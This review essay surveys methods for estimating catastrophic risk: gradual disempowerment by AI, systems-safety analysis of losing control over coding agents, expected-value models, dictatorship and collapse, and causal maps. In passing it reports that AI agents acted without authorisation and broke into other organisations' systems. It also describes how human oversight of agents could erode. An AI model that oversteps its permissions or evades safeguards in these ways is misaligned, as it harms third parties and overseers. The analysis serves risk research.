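In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an existential catastrophe that happens without a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, institutions could prosper without looking after people.

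In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people can buy what they want because someone pays them to work. If AI did the work instead, they would lose their wages, and unless they owned shares or the government supported them, companies would have less reason to make things for them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to a faster competitor that didn't.

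For states, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxes and often give citizens less say. This evidence is useful because it comes from real countries, but it doesn't show that citizens must lose their say. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. AI could go further than oil by also replacing police and soldiers. Even dictators have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse.

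Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of influence in one area to weaken people's position in the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This protects their incomes, but they now depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. If the state later cut the payments, they would have little power to object. A remedy for economic disempowerment could therefore make political disempowerment worse.

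The final outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but have little say over what happens, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Ordinary statistics might not show relative disempowerment, since output, incomes and public services could all be improving. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in 2019 that machine learning would improve our ability to "get what we can measure" and could cause a slow catastrophe. In his account, measurability affects the risk itself as well as research on it, because AI systems pursue measurable targets at the expense of what people really want.

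### Whether people would resist or recover

People might notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind their rivals. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that reinforces the risk but not feedback that would slow it, such as protests and political movements. The expectation of powerful AI could provoke such a reaction before the technology arrives, as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run on it.

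Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and changes in cultural norms. But neither work examines when resistance would succeed. Doing so could change the conclusion, because protest might lead governments to keep people in important roles, while a violent conflict over AI could become a catastrophe in itself. As with the famine after an asteroid impact, researchers have described the pressure on society in more detail than how society would respond.

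To be an existential catastrophe, a loss of influence must also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. The second condition is harder to establish, because a survey of people's influence today can't show whether they could regain it in 50 years. Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument for permanence than Kasirzadeh, because automated security forces could defeat any later revolt. Their argument requires AI that can replace people in almost every role, including physical ones, so people would probably have many years to reverse course.

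### Proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people need to measure disempowerment to deal with it, and they propose indicators for each area. All of the indicators could mislead:

| Area | Proposed indicators | A possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make | When a lawyer uses AI to write a contract, it's unclear how much of the fee to credit to AI |
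| Culture | The share of popular content that AI systems create | People may still choose the ideas and direct the work |
| State | The complexity of laws, and AI's role in courts, security and policymaking | Laws were already too complex for most people to follow |

The indicators mostly track how much AI systems do, which is easier to measure than how much influence people have lost. A society could still decide its own future while using AI for nearly everything, and it could lose control of important areas even if it used AI in only a few. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the problem and list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

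A deeper difficulty is that gradual loss of control has no baseline to measure it against. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so there is no moment at which it hands over control. The loss would come from many separate decisions to delegate, most of them sensible. Formal institutions might not reveal the loss either. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that loss of control still needs a formal definition even for military AI, and suggests looking for trends over time once researchers have one.

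Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, made a first attempt to measure something related. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their values with its own or lead them to act against their values. The most common serious problem was the potential for severe distortion of beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated the conversations with these problems higher than average, so training models on user approval could make the problems worse.

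Sharma and colleagues say they would like to measure every form of disempowerment, but chose this one because it was tractable. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations. Their measure could show no problem even if Kulveit and colleagues' scenario came true. For example, a worker who loses her job to AI, understands why and acts on her own values would not count as disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, even if she had no influence left over the economy. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they explain the difference carefully. Citing the low rate as evidence that gradual disempowerment isn't happening would introduce bias.

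People have estimated the probability of the wider scenario even though it is hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI. Like Ord's figures, this is a personal judgement, and nobody could tell from monitoring whether it was right until very late.

### Systems methods for loss of control

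*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examines a narrower setting, an AI company that uses its own agents to write code. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues first considered estimating a chain of probabilities, as Hellman did for nuclear war. This method works for human cyberattacks because security specialists have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records.

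They found that the approach fails at every stage for loss of control. Researchers have no agreed list of the steps that would lead to it, no catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing numbers. The lack of an agreed list may be the most serious problem. Hellman had no past nuclear exchange to count either, but he could describe how a crisis might lead to one.

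Carlucci and colleagues also rejected fault trees, because these trace an accident to the failure of individual parts. Loss of control might instead come from parts that all work as designed but interact badly. They chose three methods from safety engineering that allow for this:

| Method | Question | Examples of what it identified |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published safety plans describe a complete system of control? | The plans don't say who can pause or restrict a model's use, or who must report incidents |
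| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | How could an action meant to keep the system safe fail to do so? | Staff shut down an agent after it has already done the damage |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could safeguards weaken through ordinary work, even if nothing fails? | Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and check the code less independently |

The third method produced the findings least like those of an ordinary capability test. For instance, staff might grant a few exceptions to security rules, switch off alarms that rarely find anything and leave review procedures unchanged while agents write more code. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken several safeguards. AI-written code could also gradually fill the codebase and its tests, so people would judge new AI work by standards set by earlier AI work.

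Nobody has confirmed that these possible problems occur. Carlucci and colleagues built their example from public documents, and they accept that other analysts might identify different hazards. The third method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the safeguards, which may not hold for a deceptive AI system. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards because rankings would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave that to the companies, which have the necessary data.

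Much of the missing information would be easy to measure. A company could record how long staff take to respond to an alarm, how many code changes each reviewer handles and how many exceptions to the security rules remain in force. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving auditors the full data in confidence. As with METR's report on Anthropic, the main obstacle is that outsiders lack access to the data.

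Chin's earlier study is broader and less detailed. It gives one illustrative pathway for each of the six risks and also assigns no probabilities. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, AI takes over most jobs and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin compares this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices in under half an hour. The crash shows how slow adoption of automation can lead to sudden failure, but prices soon recovered, so it is poor evidence for a permanent loss.

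Chin recommends STPA for non-linear risks, and Carlucci and colleagues show what it can add. They extend the analysis from the model to the company that uses it, but they treat wider social harm as a separate subject, so their methods do not cover the economies and states that concern Kulveit and colleagues.

Events in 2026 supplied some of the evidence on behaviour that Carlucci and colleagues lacked. A capability test shows what a system can do when asked, but not what it tends to do unasked. That tendency had been hard to observe, and METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it planned to start tracking unintended behaviour systematically in 2026. During that year, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had acted without authorisation, including by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. These cases are direct evidence that some systems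 will take harmful actions that nobody requested. They don't show how often this happens, because companies can report only what they notice, and outsiders rarely know how many times agents had the opportunity and behaved well. As with near misses in nuclear history, an analyst still has to judge how easily each case could have ended worse.

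## Expected-value models: the outcomes and quantities they leave out

A funder can't decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe from its probability alone, so some philosophers use expected-value models. These models multiply the fall in the probability of extinction by the value of the future lives that survival would make possible. Because they measure value by counting lives, they can leave out bad futures in which nobody dies early.

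### How the models work

The best-known example comes from Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for 100 years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of

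10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million lives. This is the most conservative of Bostrom's estimates, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

The result depends on Bostrom's stated moral assumptions that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. Someone who saw no value in creating new people would count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and would value the same action at about 80 lives.

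### Cumulative risk

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts a similar moral view for the sake of argument but criticises the calculation. He first objects that it treats the risk over the whole future as if people today controlled it. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people to live. If the risk is *r* per century, the chance of that is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which reaches even 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about 1.8 in a million. Many people who use these models put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. A seemingly tiny reduction in that total risk could therefore require extraordinary safety for a billion years, and people who don't yet exist would have to do most of the work.

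This criticism is weaker if the risk could change. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, has a one in 1,000 chance of being safe for a billion years. Lowering this century's risk by one in 100,000 then raises the chance of that long future by Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

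### Background risk

Thorstad's second criticism is that the models ignore other risks. People who escape one catastrophe may die in the next, so preventing the first is worth less than the full value of the future. He develops this argument in another paper, *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that Ord proposed.

Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

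*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. It prevents extinction with probability *fr*. If it does, humanity gets the rest of this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The expected gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

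The risk cancels out. A higher risk means that the action prevents extinction more often, but it also shortens the future that people can expect afterwards. Here is the effect of cutting this century's risk by 10%:

| Risk per century | Value of the future before | Value of the future after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | 4.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 2% | 49*v* | 49.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | 999.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

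If an action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a high background risk makes it less valuable. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2% but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%. Even cutting a 20% risk to 18% in every future century would gain only about 0.56*v*.

A tenth of a century's value is still large, equivalent to a billion lives if ten billion people live in that century. But few actions could cut the total risk by 10%, and an action that cut it by a trillionth would be worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad concludes that preventing extinction may be valuable, but not astronomically valuable.

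Value that grows over time would make reducing risk worth more, though mostly where risk is low. If each century's value rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. A 10% cut in risk would then be worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20% and 50*v* at a risk of 0.2%.

Thorstad applies the criticism to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With their power-law estimates of the risk, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad's corrections change the cost as follows:

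| Calculation | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, without background risk | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| With background risk, and a cut in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same gain, so the programme could be a reasonable purchase for a government but a poor one for a donor. This conclusion depends heavily on the background risk, and the 20% figure comes from the same kind of personal judgement as Ord's table.

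### Whether the dangerous period will end

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is living through a "time of perils" because its technology has outgrown its wisdom, and if it survives this period, the risk will fall and stay low.

Suppose the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and then drops permanently to *q*. The safe period is worth *S* = *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains

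*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *S*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than *fv*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. These are the gains from a 10% cut when the risk starts at 20%:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
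| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 27*v* | 0.1*v* |

A short dangerous period can make the action over 1,000 times as valuable as it would be under constant risk. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a one in 70,000 chance of reaching safety, and the gain falls back to 0.1*v*.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the largest risks in Ord's table come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but natural hazards are a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad does not address the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by helping people manage every other risk. This is a large gap, since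 many of the people who worry most about AI also expect it to do this.

The reply doesn't require certainty that the risk will fall. If there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls, the expected gain is still about 16*v*. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point about the 0.1% annual risk in Stern's review, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Giving the two rates equal weight yields an average of 5,500 years, or an annual risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

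Averaging in this way is mathematically correct, but it makes the answer depend on the most optimistic guess. A 1% chance that the later risk is one in a billion per century would raise the gain to about 160,000*v*. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 1% chance of such safety from a 0.001% chance. Nobody can therefore measure the quantity that matters most in the model, and including it greatly favours work to reduce existential risk.

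### Population

Thorstad's third criticism is that the models use the number of people a place could support instead of the number likely to live there. MacAskill, for example, imagines ten billion people living on Earth for 500 million years. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears extended the projected decline in population beyond this century and calculated that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. On that estimate, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk would save about 300 future lives instead of 100 million.

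Thorstad adds that a smaller future makes wars and famines more important relative to extinction, because the births they prevent would be a larger share of all future births. Raising the birth rate could also matter as much as preventing extinction, at least for someone who values creating more people.

Some groups have more children than others and could eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often don't follow their parents' example. These points make a lasting decline plausible, but a projection over many centuries is much less reliable than one to 2100. If there is even a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected number is at least 10¹⁴, more than 3,000 times the projected 30 billion. An analyst who used only the projection because it starts from good birth records would show measurability bias, which in this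 case would lower the priority of existential risk.

### Lasting dictatorship

A model that counts only lives would rate a permanent world dictatorship as a success if it ruled over billions of people. Thorstad's models also leave out such a dictatorship, because they treat every existential catastrophe as extinction. His reasons are that many of the estimates he criticises do the same, that other existential catastrophes might leave little of value, and that including them would complicate the models.

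In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a government that controls nearly every part of life could rule the whole world for a very long time. He summarised the argument on the blog Econlib (2005). The main totalitarian regimes of the 20th century didn't last. Nazi rule ended within 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asked whether this was luck or something inherent in such regimes.

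His answer depends on succession. To last, a regime needs new leaders who are as committed as the old ones. But it also has to keep up with freer countries, and doing so exposes its future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. A world government would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals. A technology that made succession easier, perhaps by extending a ruler's life, would also help a regime last.

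A later Econlib post (2008) gives Caplan's estimate of a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000. He admitted that this involved guesswork. If the chance is the same in each century, it is about 0.5% per century, or five times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because humanity could still recover its prospects if the dictatorship eventually fell.

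Several later works consider how such a regime might arise, but none of them estimates the rate at which this would happen. Ord's book includes dystopias that a small group imposes on everyone else, and others that people can't escape even though nobody wants them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* recommends work by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who worry about leaders with sadistic or psychopathic traits.

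There are plenty of data on ordinary dictatorships. Barbara Geddes and two colleagues compiled a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes from between 1946 and 2010. Suppose such a regime has the same chance of falling each year and lasts 50 years on average. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about two in a billion. If having no rivals raised the average to 500 years, the chance would be about 14%. We can't tell from the data which average to use for a world government, because every regime in the dataset had foreign rivals. A reader of Caplan's summary suggested ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years without much outside pressure, but Egypt had some 30 dynasties and several periods of breakdown.

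Leaving dictatorship out of a model can change which policy looks best. Caplan warns that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about a worse catastrophe. Suppose a powerful world authority would lower the chance of extinction by two percentage points but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one. In a model that includes only extinction, the authority would be worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if life under the dictatorship were worth half as much as a good future. If the dictatorship were as bad as a good future is good, the benefit and the harm would cancel. The choice depends on a moral judgement as well as two uncertain probabilities.

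### Collapse without recovery

A count of deaths also leaves out whether the survivors rebuild. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second is far worse because it also destroys the future. Thorstad retells the example in a blog post, *High Risk, Low Reward*, and adds that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt" after the first war. If it were never rebuilt, most of the difference in how bad the two wars are would disappear.

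Bostrom also expects that people would eventually rebuild, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent recovery. He thinks an endless cycle of collapses is even harder to imagine, because its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, even though each new civilisation could learn from the last.

Some historical evidence suggests that civilisation could recover from a collapse. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently. Europe lost at least a third of its population to the Black Death in the 14th century and regained its earlier numbers within about two centuries. Greece lost writing after about 1200 BC and regained it some 400 years later. But the Greeks did so by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, and after a worldwide collapse there might be no neighbour to learn from.

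No society has ever had to rebuild an industrial economy without outside help. Industrialisation began only once and spread from there, so we can't estimate from history how likely it is to happen again. Survivors of a collapse would have books and scrap metal that the first industrialists lacked, but people have already used much of the coal and ore that was easiest to reach. MacAskill argued in a 2022 book that recovery is likely but that burning the remaining accessible coal would make it harder.

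Ord's nuclear estimate, like Pamlin and Armstrong's, includes an unstated judgement about recovery. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over the next century. Combined with his estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, this implies that about one in 50 such wars would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. If the proportion were one in five, the nuclear risk would be ten times higher. No record of past collapses is good enough to rule out either figure.

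### Why the models leave these things out

Modellers seem to leave out background risk and population decline for convenience, not because they are hard to measure. Multiplying a population by a number of years is much simpler than modelling how both could change. Published estimates exist for both omitted quantities, and people who cite a high total risk often leave that risk out when they estimate the value of work on a single hazard.

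Measurability better explains the neglect of dictatorship and recovery, though not completely. Caplan gave a number for dictatorship, just as others have for AI. The outcome is also hard to define without deciding what makes a future good. Bostrom notes that extinction is a purely descriptive category, whereas calling a future badly flawed requires a value judgement. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* considers a definition based on extinction and other descriptive ones. A modeller who uses extinction alone avoids both the moral dispute and the missing data.

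Most of the models also assume that future lives will be good on balance. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, argues that this may be impossible to know, because even expert political forecasts become little better than chance within about five years. If a good future and an equally bad one are equally likely, the expected value of the long-term future is zero, and preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives that the event itself would take. But complete ignorance is a strong assumption. With a 51% chance of a good future and a 49% chance of an equally bad one, 10¹⁶ lives would still have an expected value equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁴ good ones.

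Correcting these omissions can therefore raise or lower the priority of existential risk. Accounting for background risk and a shrinking population lowers it, while accounting for a chance of lasting safety raises it. The possibility of permanent collapse is a further reason to prevent large disasters. The possibility of dictatorship is a reason to protect political freedom, but it also makes survival less valuable if a bad future is likely. *Democratising Risk* asks researchers to state the moral and empirical assumptions behind their risk analyses. Doing so would at least show readers which of these corrections an estimate includes.

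Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, so governments may not need a model of the distant future. They argue that the usual case for prevention, based on future lives, would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject those sacrifices. Using Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate a 17% chance that a catastrophe will kill at least five billion people in the next century. For the average American, this means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. If Ord's figure for AI were ten times too high, the 1% would fall only to about 0.5%, so there would still be a strong case for prevention. Their approach gives little weight to recovery, which mostly benefits people born later. They suggest that governments fund refuges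 to help survivors rebuild, but only as much as today's voters are willing to pay for.

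## Causal maps of how risk factors interact

Rankings and expected-value models usually give each catastrophe its own probability and leave out how one could make another more likely. A causal loop diagram can show such effects without putting numbers on them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, with a plus sign if the two change in the same direction and a minus sign if they change in opposite directions. For instance, a bigger harvest lowers the price of grain, so the arrow from harvest to price has a minus sign. A series of arrows that leads back to its starting point is a feedback loop. The arrows record what the mapmakers believe and don't amount to formal causal inference, according to *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to doctors.

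Causal maps should avoid measurability bias if the bias comes from the need for numbers. *Re-framing the threat of global warming* (Richards, Lupton and Allwood, 2021) maps how climate change could cause societies to collapse through food shortages.

### How Richards and colleagues built their map

Historians have partly blamed natural climate change for the decline of the Classic Maya and the Akkadian Empire, but no modern society has collapsed in the same sense. Richards and colleagues therefore looked for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration, which all contribute to a collapse.

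They searched a catalogue of academic publications and reviewed about 3,000 results. They kept peer-reviewed articles in English that used data, covered the period from 1990 to 2019 and dealt mainly with the path from climate change through food to one of the three outcomes. They made an exception for one book, the 2004 update of *The Limits to Growth*, because it describes World3, a computer model of population, industry and resources that had come up in the search. This left 41 works, of which 20 were on conflict, 12 on emigration and nine on starvation. They then combined the works in four steps:

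1. They drew a separate diagram for each work, marking which arrows came from its own analysis and which came from its literature review or an untested hypothesis. The 41 diagrams had about 950 variables and 1,150 arrows.
2. They grouped similar variables and defined each group for a whole country. Drought, sea level rise and crop disease all became "environmental risk factors". Water and land had the same arrows to other variables, so they became "natural resources".
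3. They redrew the arrows between the groups. If a study linked world food prices directly to conflict, the new route went through national food prices, people's access to food and food insecurity. Where studies disagreed about an effect, the version with the most support went on the map.
4. They made an arrow thicker each time a link in one of the 41 diagrams supported it, and used colour to show the type of evidence, such as statistics or interviews.

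The finished map has 39 variables and 105 arrows, and software counted 32,000 feedback loops in it. So few arrows can form so many loops because the loops share arrows. For example, a circuit with ten stages and two possible routes at each stage contains 1,024 loops.

### Following one loop

In one of the loops, hunger leads to conflict, which makes hunger worse. If fighting does this by keeping farmers off their land, the loop has four arrows:

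1. Food insecurity rises, so conflict rises (+).
2. Conflict rises, so food production falls (−).
3. Food production falls, so less food is available (+).
4. Less food is available, so food insecurity rises further (−).

Multiplying the signs shows whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing. Here the two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing, and a change in any variable leads to further change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing and counteracts the change. Balancing loops aren't always good. For example, starvation eases a food shortage by reducing the population and therefore the demand for food.

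Climate change can start the loop through a drought that ruins a harvest, but the signs on the map don't show how much the loop then adds to food insecurity. Suppose the drought raises food insecurity by 10 points on some scale, and each trip round the loop adds 30% of the previous rise. The total rise is 10/(1 − 0.3), or about 14 points. If each trip adds 90%, the total is 100 points, and at 100% or more the rise continues until something outside the loop stops it. A country could cope with the first case and collapse in the third, but all three look the same on the map. A loop that takes a month also looks the same as one that takes 20 years. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that a static diagram can't show delays or disproportionate effects.

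The loop may also not exist in any one country. About two-thirds of the works each cover a single region or country, mainly in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. If one study finds that hunger led to fighting in one country, and another finds that fighting reduced harvests somewhere else, the combined map shows a loop that neither study found.

### How a system amplifies a shock or weakens over time

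*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback loops to explain more generally how the world could fail. It compares the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small push, balancing loops return the ball to the valley, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge, where reinforcing loops carry it down into a worse valley.

Arnscheidt and colleagues use the term "amplification" for cases where a shock does far more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's responses can also amplify a shock, as when export bans push food prices even higher.

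A catastrophe can start within society as well as with an outside shock such as an asteroid. Governments and companies created nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, often because it made sense for each of them individually. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that talk of "the system" can hide who is responsible. They cite a finding that 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date.

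The valley can also become shallower over the years, until a push that was once harmless is enough to tip the system out of it. Arnscheidt and colleagues name three trends that may be making it shallower: countries are more connected, they depend on fewer crops and suppliers, and most people now need advanced technology to survive. Their framework also includes latent risks, which are dormant dangers such as termination shock.

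They illustrate the first trend with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year, so that one falls every year on average. Tied together, they have a 0.1% chance a year of all falling, which lowers the average to one-tenth of a ladder a year. After 50 years there is a 95% chance that no tied ladder has fallen, in which case anyone who relied on the records would think them perfectly safe.

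World trade may be similar. Famines have killed a far smaller share of humanity in the past 50 years than in the century before, partly because traders and aid agencies can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections protect people from small shocks, and we can't tell from the famine record how well those connections would work in a very large one. But their paper is a review with no new data, and it doesn't estimate how much more likely a very large failure has become. The claim that the world is becoming more vulnerable to global catastrophe is plausible but unproven.

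### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a scenario into three parts without drawing arrows between them: which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not prevent or limit it. A critical system is anything whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the body's organs to the food supply. The table applies both frameworks to an asteroid impact. Its first three rows are Avin and colleagues' own example.

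| Framework | Part | In an asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Critical system | The world's food supply |
| | Means of spread | Dust that travels through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight |
| | Failure of prevention or mitigation | Nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid |
| Arnscheidt and colleagues | Hazard | The asteroid |
| | Amplification | Export bans that turn a shortage into a famine |
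| | Vulnerability | Dependence on a few staple crops and exporters |
| | Latent risk | Survivors who can't rebuild industry because the easily mined coal is gone |

The classification is better for finding shared remedies. Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and means of spread. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars overlap there because all three could reduce sunlight, so an analyst who studied only one of them could undervalue ways of producing food without it. Avin and colleagues caution that a remedy's priority depends on probability, effectiveness and cost as well as its usefulness against several risks. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think this approach gets around some of our ignorance, since a government can strengthen a weak point without knowing which hazard will strike it.

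But the grid treats scenarios separately, so it cannot show that a nuclear war might start a pandemic. Arnscheidt and colleagues' framework allows for one hazard triggering another, though it gives less detail about which systems would fail.

The grid also omits the third part of the classification, the failure of prevention and mitigation. Avin and colleagues considered such failures important, and they discuss the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. But including these failures in the grid would have split each scenario into many. A pandemic that spreads because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases would be a separate scenario from one that escapes from a laboratory, and the escape could itself involve careless staff, bad incentives or weak international inspection.

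The grid omits the human response, as do the studies of asteroids and volcanoes. Difficulty of measurement can't be the reason here, because the grid contains no numbers. Human failures come in too many combinations to fit in a table, which may also explain some of their absence from quantitative work.

### How an arrow changes a probability

If failed harvests and war each have a 10% chance of causing a collapse this century, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. An arrow from failed harvests to war on a causal map would mean that they are not independent, because failed harvests affect the chance of war.

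The effect of the arrow depends on how often harvests fail without causing a collapse. If every failure caused one, the answer would stay at 19% however much failed harvests increased the risk of war, because the extra wars would come only after a collapse had already happened. So assume instead that harvests fail with a 50% chance and that one failure in five causes a collapse, which still gives 10%. Assume also that the failure comes before any war, and that it raises the chance of a collapse from war from 10% to 30%, whether or not the failure itself causes a collapse. There are then two ways to avoid a collapse:

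- Harvests don't fail, and war causes no collapse: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Harvests fail, but neither the failure nor war causes a collapse: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28

The chance of avoiding a collapse is 73%, so the chance of at least one is 27%. The table compares this result with the results under other assumptions. In the middle column, harvests fail less often, but half of the failures cause a collapse.

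| Effect of failed harvests on the chance of a collapse from war | Harvests fail with a 20% chance | Harvests fail with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| It rises from 10% to 30% | 21% | 27% |
| It triples, but its average over all cases is still 10% | 17.9% | 18.5% |

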